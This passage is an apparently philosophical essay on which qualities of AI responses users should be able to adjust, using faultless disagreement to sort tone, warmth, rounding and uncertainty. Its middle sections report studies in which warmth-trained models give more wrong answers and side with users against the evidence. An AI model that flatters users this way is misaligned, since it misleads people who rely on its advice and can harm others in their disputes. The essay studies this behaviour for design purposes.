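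thezvi would let users bind themselves more firmly, so that undoing the earlier rule takes real effort. The test can't decide between him and OpenAI. The user who made the rule thought that avoiding sweets mattered more than enjoying them, and the same user now thinks the reverse. Neither judgement need be a mistake. If nobody may overrule the person who will eat the cake, somebody still has to say whether that means the person who made the rule or the person who is hungry.

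### ChatGPT's menu

Most of the controls in ChatGPT's personalisation menu, such as those for emoji and layout, match the passes in the table. Warmth is contested.

In 2025, OpenAI also committed to never letting customisation or personalisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products override a rule above guideline level. This presumably concerns adjustments the products make on a user's behalf, since users can still override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction. On that reading, choosing a friendlier tone from the menu should not change the facts a user gets.

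Most people will probably leave such menus alone, so the default matters as well, and OpenAI revises it often. According to its release notes, OpenAI made the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational on 22 January 2026 and made the model's tone "more measured and grounded" on 10 February. On 28 May it updated a later model to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers. OpenAI presented the February and May changes as improvements in style and quality, and for most users they may well have been. But if formality and layout pass the test, a user who preferred the bullets was not wrong, and she has some claim to a way of getting them back.

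Another ChatGPT control, available since September 2025, lets users choose how long some models think before answering. A shorter time gives a faster answer, while a longer one is for questions where depth and accuracy matter more. The test seems at first to forbid this control, because it lets users give up some accuracy for speed, and accuracy is not a matter of taste.

The test can still permit the control, because a user who chooses a shorter thinking time is weighing speed against the risk of error, not choosing a wrong answer. Ana may accept a higher risk when she wants ideas for dinner and refuse it when she asks about her tax return. Neither choice is a mistake if she knows roughly what she is giving up. OpenAI offers a similar justification when it promises users clear controls "when there are meaningful tradeoffs".

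However, OpenAI still controls the scale, like any developer that offers sliders for weights. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the Standard and Light thinking times because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally shortened the Extended time and did not restore it until 4 February. For more than three weeks, users were still free to choose the weight, but those who had chosen Extended were wrong about what they would get, because the same label now meant less thinking than before.

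### The reasons developers give

OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the level that users can change most easily, because it wants to avoid paternalism. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) connected this freedom with the idea that people should be able to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI's main reason for root-level rules is to prevent harm. It also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational damage among its goals.

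Defaults exist to make a model's behavior predictable. Someone who asks for code may want a detailed explanation or just something to run, and OpenAI argues that a stated default lets people know what to expect. Making truthfulness harder to change than tone is meant to preserve trust as well as predictability. None of these reasons is about whether both sides of a disagreement can be right.

OpenAI comes closest to that idea when it explains why a capable model still needs written rules. In subjects with "objective success criteria, like math", intelligence can often replace detailed rules. Elsewhere, a model often faces questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". This could mean that there is no correct answer, so a disagreement might be faultless, or that there is one but people can't agree on it, so somebody is wrong.

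The test would leave such questions to each user, but even on the first reading, OpenAI argues that where intelligence can't find the answer, a company needs published rules that people can examine and dispute, so that the model isn't left to decide. Both conclusions can be right about different questions. A public debate about how many emoji everyone should receive would be pointless, since each user can choose her own number. It would be more useful to debate what a model should refuse to do for anyone, because one user's choice may affect others.

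OpenAI has also asked members of the public what they want from its models. It says it focused on preferences that participants shared, then adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed some and set others aside. This is a sensible way to choose defaults. To decide what users should be able to adjust, a developer would need to study the same responses for lasting disagreements, including those of small minorities whom the shared default doesn't suit.

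Faultlessness may still help explain why OpenAI's line between tone and truth is in roughly the right place. According to Clubic, OpenAI writes that a user should never have to wonder whether she would have received a better answer without personalisation. She has little reason to wonder about emoji, because the better answer for her is the one she prefers. But if she asks for the boiling point of ethanol, adjusting the answer to her preferences can't make it more accurate and could make it less so. A company that cared only about trust would therefore have good reason to treat the two differently, even if it had never considered whether disputes about emoji are faultless.

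CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares OpenAI's updated guidelines with the written constitution Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models. According to thezvi, OpenAI writes rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. An emphasis on character suggests another way to justify the verdicts in the table. A good doctor may joke with one patient and be formal with another, but she doesn't change the dose to please either. Her manner can vary because honesty and competence don't require any particular manner, whether or not disputes about manner are faultless.

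This reasoning would treat explicit instructions differently from the way OpenAI's levels of authority do. If a patient openly asks his doctor to call a dangerous dose safe, the doctor has more reason to ask why he wants to hear that than to say it. But she could read the same words aloud as a character in a play without being dishonest, because she wouldn't be telling anybody that the dose is safe.

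## Qualities that pass the test but affect accuracy or other people

Training a language model to sound friendlier can also change what it says, so a user who sets its tone may be setting more than a matter of taste. This is a problem for sufficiency, the half of the test that lets users set any quality people can disagree about faultlessly.

### The case for leaving taste to the user

The best argument that passing the test is enough starts from Kölbel's point that judgements of taste depend on the person making them. Whether Ana should call a chatty tone pleasant depends on how she reacts to it, and she knows that better than the developer does. She will also read the answers, and she can change the setting back if she chooses badly. For these reasons, no one else seems to have a better claim to choose.

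A developer who offers no tone setting still chooses a tone, since every answer has one. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that users inherit a model's values from its training and from corporate decisions rather than choosing them, so a small number of developers can nudge the values of whole populations. Settings would return some of that influence to users. They also let people have things that few would want by default, such as insults, which do little harm to someone who has asked for them. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks the model to roast her, and the model should generally put her request above its default rule against abuse.

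This argument depends on two assumptions, either of which can be false: that a setting changes only the quality it is named for, and that it affects only the person who chooses it.

### Warmth and wrong answers

The warmth of an answer is as clearly a matter of taste as its formality. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether making a model warmer changes how often it is right. They released an earlier version as a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

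The researchers selected 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 of the model's responses. GPT-4o rewrote each response to be warmer. It was told to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, but to preserve every factual detail. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals to check that the facts were preserved. They then trained five models, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the warmer responses.

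Each model answered the same questions on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and disinformation before and after this training. All the questions had clear correct answers. Error rates before training ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the task. After training, they rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. A summary from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives an example. Most models answer that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

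In other versions of the questions, the user also mentioned an emotion, praised the model or stated a wrong answer that she believed. The gap between the warm models and the originals depended on what she added:

| What the user added | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
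| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. But accuracy fell clearly more for users who were sad or mistaken, and sad users may be especially likely to choose a warmer model.

Further training can damage a model whatever the examples contain. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with responses rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, whose knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed most of the problem. Making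 models warmer with a written instruction instead of training had smaller and less consistent effects, but one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

### A dispute about the cause

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They added a control that the earlier study lacked, a model trained on conversations from the same source with the responses left in their original tone. These neutral models got worse too. Llama-8b's score fell from 0.39 to 0.25 on mathematics and from 0.74 to 0.65 on common misconceptions. The warm version also scored 0.65 on misconceptions, and did slightly better on mathematics than Llama-8b had before the training. The warm version did at least as well as the neutral one in eight of twelve comparisons, which covered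 three models and tests of trivia, misconceptions, medicine and honesty. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, of about 8 billion parameters, while the cold control used larger ones, which may be harder to damage. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions about misconceptions and medicine, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models write free-form answers, which leave a warm model more room to be evasive. When Shi and colleagues trained on 4,803 examples that matched the tests better, uniform warmth still lowered the honesty scores of all three models, by 0.09 to 0.23. When they instead matched the tone to the task (direct for mathematics, professional for medicine and warm for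 emotional support), honesty scores fell less for two of the models and rose for the third.

Their results with written instructions were mixed as well. As the instructions to GPT-4o-mini became warmer, its mathematics score fell steadily from 0.915 to 0.846. One warm instruction raised Llama-8b's mathematics score from 0.39 to 0.65 but halved its medical reasoning score. A developer therefore can't tell whether a warmth setting is safe without testing the particular model, method and kind of question.

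Someone who thinks passing the test is sufficient can reply that a user who asks for warmth hasn't asked for errors, and that if she gets them, the developer has built the setting badly and should fix it. This seems right about warmth in general, and matching the tone to the task may be part of the fix. But a user can only choose among the settings that exist. If the warmer one is less accurate, she gives up accuracy without knowing it, whereas someone who picks a shorter thinking time knows roughly what she is giving up.

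### Offering only the range that is safe

Until there is a complete fix, the developer can measure the side effect and limit the setting. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on models' habits of speech, recommends measuring factual accuracy and the tendency to affirm users' beliefs when testing any change of persona. The developer would first decide how many extra errors are too many, then ask the model the same questions at several levels of warmth.

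Suppose that the developer will accept at most one percentage point more errors than at level 0. These error rates are invented:

| Warmth level | Plain questions | Questions from a sad user with a wrong belief | Offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 14.0% | Yes |
| 1 | 10.1% | 14.2% | Yes |
| 2 | 10.2% | 14.5% | Yes |
| 3 | 10.7% | 18.9% | No |
| 4 | 12.5% | 26.0% | No |

Level 3 would pass if it were tested only on plain questions, because errors on those rise by just 0.7 points. The results for sad and mistaken users show that it should not pass.

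The test also has to be large enough. Suppose that moving from level 0 to level 2 changes the result on 4 per cent of the questions, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. With 1,000 questions, the estimated increase of 0.5 points has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the true increase could easily be over the limit. With 10,000 questions, the margin is about 0.4 points, and the developer can be fairly confident that level 2 is within the limit.

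The testing would have to be repeated for each new model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable and disagreeable personas to 13 open-weight models. Agreeable personas made some models much more sycophantic, but had no effect or the opposite effect on others. Other settings also need testing, including length. In Ibrahim and colleagues' data, each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors. This doesn't show that shortening an answer makes it less accurate, but it is a reason to check before offering very short answers.

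Most users would still get the tone they want under this repair. However, the limit on errors is unrelated to faultless disagreement, and somebody has to choose it. One extra error in a hundred may be acceptable for film trivia but far too many for doses of medicine.

### When "too critical" means "disagrees with me"

Suppose Ana shows the model her plan to open a café. It replies that her costs will exceed her takings by £1,500 a month and that she shouldn't sign the lease yet. "This is too critical of my plan," she says. Her complaint sounds like "this is too formal", and Ben might well prefer the bluntness. But the model could satisfy her either by making the same points more kindly or by leaving them out.

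Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how people respond to a model that takes their side. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had voted against the poster every time, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

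In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as 9 per cent better and trusted it more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a larger version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. The Decoder reports that giving the model a neutral, machine-like tone made no difference to the effect. The model's agreement seems to have caused the effect, so a developer can't prevent it just by making the model less friendly. The developer also can't rely on users' satisfaction to show that a gentler setting has changed only the tone.

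A developer can separate manner from content by comparing what each version of an answer commits the model to. It lists the claims, assessments and recommendations in the original, along with how confident the model is in each, and looks for them in the gentler version:

| Original answer | Same content, kinder manner | Different content |
|---|---|---|
| "You will lose £1,500 a month." | "You've put a lot of work into this, but on these figures you will lose £1,500 a month." | "Money may be a little tight at first." |
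| "Don't sign the lease yet." | "I'd wait to sign the lease until the figures balance." | "Trust your instincts about the lease." |
| The loss comes first | The loss follows a sentence of encouragement | The loss comes after a page of compliments |

The last row is the least obvious. A reader who stops reading halfway through the compliments will think the model approved of her plan, even though the text still contains every original claim.

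Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built a benchmark that scores manner and content separately. In each of its 500 scenarios, a simulated user sends a model five messages and often presses it to change its answer. Another language model then judges the conversation twice. For sycophancy, it finds the sentence that most favours the user and checks whether the advice would change if that sentence were removed. For emotional support, it ignores the warm words and checks whether the reply still addresses the person who shared the problem. A reply also fails on sycophancy if it opens with praise and hides its main objection among minor corrections.

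The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Under ordinary instructions, the models failed 26 to 64 per cent of the sycophancy scenarios. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced this sharply but made most of them colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent on sycophancy but rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent on emotional support. A third instruction, asking for both firmness and warmth, brought those rates to 24.9 and 0.9 per cent. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote that instruction to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a developer can offer a kinder model that isn't much more agreeable.

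Someone who thinks passing the test is enough might object that some of the content is also a matter of taste. Ana may decide how much to value independence over income and have the model judge the plan accordingly. The model may still conclude that the plan is bad, even by her standards.

If Ana sets the verdict itself, she learns nothing from it. Suppose half of her plans are good by her own standards, and the model praises 90 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones. A plan it praises then has a 75 per cent chance of being good (0.45/0.60). If her setting makes it praise 90 per cent of the bad ones too, the chance falls to 50 per cent, the same as before she asked. She may still want encouragement on a difficult day, and she can ask for it openly without mistaking it for advice.

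### Moral views and jokes about other people

Kölbel's candidates for faultless disagreement include moral value, probability and the justification of beliefs, as well as art and food. He concentrates on taste because he thinks the intuition is strongest there. But if all his candidates qualify, and faultless disagreement is enough to make a quality adjustable, users may adjust a great deal. In one of his examples, Rob thinks Brazil will probably win the World Cup and Mark disagrees, and each judges correctly given the probabilities he started with. If neither is at fault, Ana could choose the model's estimate of how likely her café is to fail. She could also choose its moral stance, and have it advise her as though promises to employees didn't matter.

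One reply is that moral disagreements aren't faultless. If one side is wrong about promises, moral stance fails the test, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that passing the test is sufficient. Many philosophers would accept this reply, though the surveys show that ordinary people are divided about moral questions.

The reply doesn't help with jokes. Suppose Ana asks the model for a joke about her colleague Carl's stammer, to tell at his leaving party. She finds the joke funny and Carl doesn't. Wright would say that moral considerations can override a claim that something is funny, so perhaps Ana should say only that the joke makes her laugh. But people often find a joke both unkind and funny, and it isn't obvious that they are mistaken about humour. If they aren't, sufficiency implies that Ana may have the joke.

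Ana isn't mistaken, but it doesn't follow that nobody may overrule her, as the case for letting her choose assumed. Carl isn't mistaken either. If being free of error gave Ana the authority to decide whether the party hears the joke, it would give Carl the same authority, and they want opposite things, so something else must settle the matter. Ana gets to adjust the emoji in her own answers because she is the one who has to read them, and that consideration favours Carl at the party.

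Office heating raises the same problem. Two colleagues can disagree faultlessly about whether 19 degrees is too cold, but being free of error doesn't entitle either of them to control the thermostat. They need a compromise, a vote or a rule about whose room it is.

The same is true of moral stance, even if moral disagreements can be faultless. Unlike a judgement about sardines, which guides only what one person eats, a manager's judgement that she may read her employees' private messages has consequences for her employees. Advice that only one person reads can also affect others. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or to consider that person's point of view. If Ana has quarrelled with her sister, a model that always takes Ana's side may keep her from apologising.

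A defender of the test can narrow the claim. "This joke is funny" and "Carl should have to listen to it" are different judgements, and only the first is a matter of taste. Ana's humour setting determines which jokes the model writes for her, but not what happens at the party. This handles the example well, but being a matter of taste is no longer enough to make a quality adjustable, because a user may set it only as far as the result is for her.

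### The argument for users' freedom

Defenders of users' freedom can object that this restriction goes too far, because almost everything people do with a model's answers affects somebody else. A persuasive cover letter hurts the other applicants. In OpenAI's example, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification, even though smoking harms the company's customers. People also choose newspapers, churches and friends whose moral and political views they share, and few would want a publisher to stop them because they might then vote or treat their neighbours differently. Readers are responsible for what they decide to do with what they read.

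If users can't choose a model's political stance, the developer's choice reaches everyone. *The social consequences of AI delegation* cites research that found consistent political leanings in widely used models, and trials in which models were at least as persuasive as people. A million users choosing for themselves will at least choose a variety of stances. A company that fixed one stance to protect third parties would influence those people far more than any single user could.

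This is a strong argument against letting a company impose its own morality, and it shows that an effect on other people isn't enough to justify taking a choice away. It is weaker when the model's decisions take effect without a responsible person reviewing them, as when the model rejects job applications according to a manager's political setting. The argument also doesn't entitle Ana to Carl's attention. She may read whatever jokes she likes, and the model can write the one about his stammer if she wants it for herself, but if she says it is for his party, the model has good reason to suggest another.

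## Qualities that fail the test but that users may still set

Under the necessity half of the test, users may set a quality only if people can disagree about it without either side being wrong. This would protect users from false answers, but it may also keep them from things they have good reason to want. For example, novelists ask models for false sentences, and drivers ask for round numbers instead of exact ones.

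### The case for fixing the facts

A user can judge an answer's tone by reading it, but she usually asks for the boiling point of ethanol because she doesn't know it, so she is in no position to choose the figure. If her settings could change it, the answer would depend on those settings instead of on the properties of ethanol.

Price argues that people check each other's claims only if disagreement is a sign of error, which supports the same conclusion. Suppose Ana's model gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and Ben's gives 1923. If settings can't affect dates, Ana and Ben have a reason to look it up, and they may discover that one of the models is unreliable. But if either of them might have adjusted the date, they can't infer an error from the difference, and a real one could go unnoticed.

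These are good reasons not to let users set the facts, but other reasons might outweigh them. Kölbel thinks the same may be true of the reason not to believe an untruth.

### Fiction, role play and one-sided argument

Suppose Ana is writing a crime novel in which a fake chemist gives himself away by saying that ethanol boils at 87 degrees. She asks the model to write his speech, and it includes the false claim. This seems to violate Necessity, because anyone who believes what the chemist says is mistaken about ethanol.

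But only the fictional chemist is claiming that ethanol boils at 87 degrees, not Ana or the model. If Ana had a co-author, they might disagree faultlessly about whether the chemist should make this mistake or a funnier one. They might also disagree about whether readers will notice the mistake, and one of them could be wrong. Neither dispute would be about ethanol's boiling point. If Ana interrupts the story to ask what the boiling point really is, the model should say 78 degrees.

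Role play works the same way. A user preparing for a job interview may have the model play a hostile manager who calls her degree worthless. She hasn't asked for the model's opinion of her degree, and she can stop the role play to ask for it.

Historical fiction is harder, because the writer wants some of the facts to be right. A reader commenting on thezvi's blog imagines writing about one of the Duke of Wellington's battles. He would want to be told that a soldier can't reload a musket lying down, but not that the Duke was at the other end of the field at that moment. For a different story, he might want accurate timing for the battle but magical weapons. He also worries that a general rule against false statements would make a model less creative and less likely to speculate, even with an exception for stories.

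The writer in this example is choosing which parts of his story should match history, not what happened. Whether a soldier could reload lying down is a question of fact, so if he asks, the model shouldn't choose its answer to suit the plot. A single "accuracy" control would serve him badly because he needs to say which facts matter.

A one-sided argument can mislead by leaving things out, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose Ben has to argue in a debate that his town should close its high street to cars, and asks a model for the best case in favour. Somebody who took the speech for a balanced survey could be misled, but Ben won't be, because he asked for one side. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's February 2025 rules allowed such requests. One rule required the model to be objective by default, and another required it to present views from any point on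 the spectrum of opinion.

Ben's request allows the model to be selective, but not to make things up. If the model invents a figure for how much shops in the next town gained from a closure, Ben will probably believe and repeat it. The model also shouldn't tell him that the speech answers the main objections if it doesn't.

Fiction and advocacy therefore don't refute the claim that passing the test is necessary, as long as the developer looks at what the model is actually claiming. Ana and Ben are protected because they know what kind of text they have asked for. If the town council published Ben's speech as an impartial report, its readers would not have that protection.

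### Rounding and simplification

Suppose the road between two cities is 384 km long, and a model gives its length as 400 km. If the answer means exactly 400 km, it is false, and a rule that users may adjust only matters of taste would stop them from asking for round numbers. Adding "about" would make the answer true, but people often leave the word out, and nobody thinks they have made a mistake.

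The philosopher Alex Davies offers a way to understand such cases in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism* (2021), a paper in Zeman's *Value in Language*. He rejects the common assumption that only special words such as "funny" make faultless disagreement possible. He thinks that whether people can disagree faultlessly depends on why they are speaking, and that ordinary descriptive words allow it too.

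He adapts an example from Mark Richard in which Mary wins a million dollars in a lottery. Didi says that Mary is rich. In a separate conversation, Naomi says that she isn't. Davies varies their reasons for asking:

- **Both are chatting** about whether rich people deserve their money. Didi and Naomi disagree, and neither is mistaken.
- **They have different practical aims.** Didi wants somebody who could help a family replace its stolen Christmas presents, and Naomi wants a buyer for a $98 million apartment. Both are right, but they don't disagree.
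- **Both want help for the family.** They disagree, and Naomi is wrong.

Davies calls a reason for making a judgement "permissive" if it leaves open two criteria that would give different verdicts. For example, people judging whether someone is rich in idle conversation can leave open how much money that takes, but looking for a buyer settles the amount. He hypothesizes that two people can disagree faultlessly only if both have permissive reasons.

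Now suppose that Ana says "It's 400 km" and Ben says "No, it isn't". On Davies's account, the result depends on what they want the distance for:

| Purpose | Is anyone wrong? | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is deciding when to set off, and Ben is claiming travel expenses | No | No |
| Both are claiming travel expenses | Ana is | Yes |
| Both are chatting about how far away a friend lives | No | Yes |

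At 80 km an hour, the rounded figure adds 12 minutes to a drive of almost five hours, which hardly matters to Ana. If Ben's employer pays 45p a kilometre and he uses the same figure, he would claim £180, which is £7.20 too much.

Only the chat about a friend is a faultless disagreement. If users could adjust only what allows faultless disagreement, they could ask for round numbers when nothing depends on them, but not when planning a drive. Contextualism raised the same problem for humour, and the same remedy works here. If the developer asks only whether both speakers can be right because their tastes or purposes differ, the model may tell Ana 400 km and Ben 384. They are choosing how precise the answer should be, which doesn't change the length of the road. The model still could not say 300, because no ordinary way of rounding 384 gives that number.

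Davies's argument also makes it risky to classify response qualities by their labels. He thinks that two people talking idly can disagree faultlessly even about the word "author", if they differ over whether an author must have authority over what a work means. He extends the point to comparisons, which usually seem to be plain measurements. The discs in a person's spine shrink during a day of standing and swell again in bed, so a girl who has been lying down with a broken leg may measure a centimetre taller than a rival who would be taller if both had spent the day in bed. Davies thinks that if their friends are only bantering about which girl is taller, they can disagree without anyone being mistaken.

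The word "funny" doesn't always produce faultless disagreement. Davies imagines two men scouting for comedy clubs whose audiences have different tastes. One reports that a comedian is funny and the other that she isn't. Both are right about their own club's audience, so they don't disagree.

In surveys such as Solt's, participants treat "tastier" and "taller" differently even when they read only the dispute, without any background. Davies replies to this apparent objection that words suggest a typical situation, which participants imagine when the researcher doesn't supply one. If he is right, raters who judge "this answer is too formal" without knowing what the answer is for may partly be reporting the purpose they imagined. That is another reason to run the survey both with and without background.

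Critics of this approach say that the disagreement disappears once the speakers explain what they meant, as it did with the basketball player. Davies, in *Elaboration and intuitions of disagreement*, had already defended the appearance of disagreement against this objection. In the later paper, he argues that such explanations work only when they reveal different purposes. Two people who differ only in where they set the threshold can still disagree. His example is the dispute between the Russian and Estonian governments over whether Estonia freely joined the Soviet Union. The two sides very likely have different ideas of what "freely" requires, yet they still disagree. The example doesn't show that such disagreement can be faultless, since many people would say that one of these governments is wrong. A developer can use the practical part of Davies's argument without settling this, which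 is that a model should find out what a number is for before rounding it.

Whether a simplification is good enough also depends on the user's purpose. "Water boils at 100 degrees" is good enough for somebody cooking pasta at sea level. In La Paz, high in the Andes, it boils at about 88 degrees, and a cook who doesn't know this may undercook her beans. If knowing about an exception would change what the user does, the short answer should at least mention it. If she is only curious, she can decide how much detail she wants.

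### How much doubt to express

Suppose Ana asks when a museum opens on Sundays, and the model is right about such questions 70 per cent of the time. Its answer could be "It opens at 10", "It probably opens at 10" or "I'm 70 per cent sure that it opens at 10". If she complains that the model hedges too much, she may mean that it is more reliable than its wording suggests, or just that she is tired of reading "probably".

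Whether the model's stated confidence matches its record is a question of fact. A model is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. This is easy to check when the model states a percentage, but when it uses a word such as "probably", somebody first has to decide how much confidence the word conveys.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a way to measure how much confidence a phrase expresses. The researchers had one language model list phrases that people use to express anything from ignorance to certainty. A second model worked each phrase into 20 sentences based on unverifiable statements, presumably so that the confidence scores would reflect the phrase and not the facts. They then fitted a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, to the scores for each phrase.

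*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people differ substantially in how much uncertainty they hear in the same words. If Ana takes "probably" to mean 60 per cent and Ben takes it to mean 85, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time when it says "probably" will leave Ana too doubtful and Ben too confident. Either of them could tell the model how they use the word, or ask for percentages, without changing how often the model is right. Many users might prefer percentages, since *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people preferred to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers.

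Users can also disagree faultlessly about when the model should mention its doubts. Suppose it gives Ana 100 answers. It is 95 per cent sure of 80 of them and 60 per cent sure of the other 20. If it is well calibrated, it will make about four mistakes in the first group and eight in the second. Ana could then choose among these settings:

| When the model warns her | Answers with a warning | Mistakes among them | Mistakes without a warning |
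|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Below 70 per cent confidence | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Below 97 per cent confidence | 100 | 12 | 0 |

With the middle setting, she sees warnings on most of the mistakes. With the strictest, every mistake has a warning, but she can't tell from the warnings which answers to check first. Ben, who checks everything anyway, may want no warnings at all. Neither of them is mistaken about how often to be warned, and the model can report its confidence accurately under either choice.

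A user is not allowed to make the model say "certainly" when it is 60 per cent sure. Leaving out the doubt can have nearly the same effect, because people usually take a flat statement as a sign of confidence. A user who has turned off the model's warnings knows that a flat statement doesn't mean the model is sure, but a friend to whom they forward the answer doesn't know this.

OpenAI drew a similar distinction in its February 2025 rules. In thezvi's list of them, expressing uncertainty was only a guideline, while the rules against lying and factual errors were at the firmer user level. Under the October 2026 version, models should be transparent about what they know and don't know, according to CNA. A model could follow a user's request for fewer warnings without breaking that rule, as long as it answered honestly when asked how sure it was.

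### The same evidence and different starting points

People can sometimes disagree faultlessly about how much confidence the evidence supports. In Kölbel's example, Rob and Mark started with different probabilities and disagree about whether Brazil will probably win the World Cup. Kölbel notes that subjectivists about probability think neither need be at fault, even if both know the same things.

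Some invented numbers show how it works. The rule for adjusting a probability is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is if Brazil will win the tournament than if they won't. Suppose Rob starts at 50 per cent, Mark starts at 20 per cent, and both think that each convincing early victory has a strength of 2:

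| | At the start | After one victory | After three victories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob | 1 to 1 (50%) | 2 to 1 (67%) | 8 to 1 (89%) |
| Mark | 1 to 4 (20%) | 2 to 4 (33%) | 8 to 4 (67%) |

If "probably" means more than 50 per cent, they disagree after one victory, although neither has miscalculated. After three victories, both think Brazil will probably win. Their starting points still affect their probabilities, but less as evidence accumulates.

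If the subjectivists are right, "Brazil will probably win" passes the test while there is little evidence, and a user may choose the starting probability. If she gives Brazil a 20 per cent chance, the model could calculate that one victory should raise this to 33 per cent, and she can see where that figure came from. Someone who isn't a subjectivist might say that Brazil's record in earlier tournaments makes one starting probability better than another. The model could mention that record and still do the calculation she asked for.

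Users may not, however, adjust how reliable the model says it is. If Rob gave each of 100 events a 67 per cent chance and Mark gave the same events 33 per cent, at most one of them could be well calibrated. Football fans seldom make enough forecasts for anyone to check their calibration, but a developer can test a model on thousands of questions. Ana may therefore choose the assumptions the model reasons from, but not the accuracy record it reports for its answers about museums.

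### Choosing to give accuracy less weight

Two users can differ faultlessly over how much accuracy to give up for speed, as with ChatGPT's thinking times. Suppose a model can answer in 2 seconds and be right 94 per cent of the time, or take 40 seconds and be right 98 per cent of the time. The slower method takes 38 seconds longer and prevents four mistakes in every 100 answers. If only time matters, it is worth using when a mistake would waste more than 38 / 0.04 = 950 seconds, or about 16 minutes, of the user's time. A wrong crossword answer might waste a minute of Ana's time, while a wrong figure in Ben's accounts might waste his afternoon. Ana can reasonably choose the fast method and Ben the slow one, but if they disagree about whether the fast method is right 94 per cent of the time, one of them is wrong.

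This seems to give users control over accuracy after all. If they may choose how much accuracy matters, and giving it less weight leads to more mistakes, they may choose to receive more mistakes. Necessity would then rule out very little, because a user who couldn't change the facts directly could give accuracy a weight of zero.

Users may decide how much accuracy matters to them, but the model still may not mislead them. Somebody who buys a cheap watch accepts that it may lose a few minutes a month, but the shop assistant still may not tell him that it keeps perfect time. Similarly, Ana can accept a greater risk of mistakes only if she knows roughly how large it is. She also expects the best answer the model can give in 2 seconds, so she hasn't agreed to a wrong answer when the model already has the right one.

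A weighted sum can give her exactly that. Suppose the model has two equally quick answers to the question about ethanol. The correct one scores 1 for accuracy and 0.7 for ease of reading, and the one that says 87 degrees scores 0 and 0.8. If Ana gives accuracy a weight of 0.05 and ease 0.95, the totals are:

- **78 degrees:** 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.715
- **87 degrees:** 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.760

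The system chooses the false answer whenever accuracy has a weight below about 0.09. Ana then gets a slightly smoother sentence with the wrong temperature, although the right one would have taken no longer. To prevent this, the developer can have the system discard any answer when it has good evidence that the answer is false, and apply her weights only to the rest. The system could then leave out the remark about atmospheric pressure to make the answer easier to read, but her weights couldn't change the boiling point it gives.

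The remaining case is the user who openly asks for a falsehood, which OpenAI's rules on explicit instructions allow. Some people keep their watches ten minutes fast so that they won't be late, and Ana might ask the model to do the same with her appointments. If she is due at the dentist at 10 and the model gives the time as 9.50, the answer is false and is meant to be acted on. The trick works only if she half forgets that she asked for it. Ana has set the accuracy of the answer itself, which makes her request different from asking for fiction or a rounded figure.

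A developer seems to have little reason to refuse. The user chose the arrangement because it helps her, and she can cancel it at any time. If so, the necessity claim is false as it stands, because users may sometimes set a quality even when one side of a disagreement about it is plainly wrong. An instruction to give the boiling point of ethanol as 87 degrees would be harder to defend, since the wrong temperature helps nobody who is distilling ethanol.

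Ana's arrangement is harmless partly because she is the only person who relies on the false time. If Ben is driving her to the dentist and asks the model when to be there, it should tell him 10 o'clock. It should tell Ana the same if she asks when the appointment really is.
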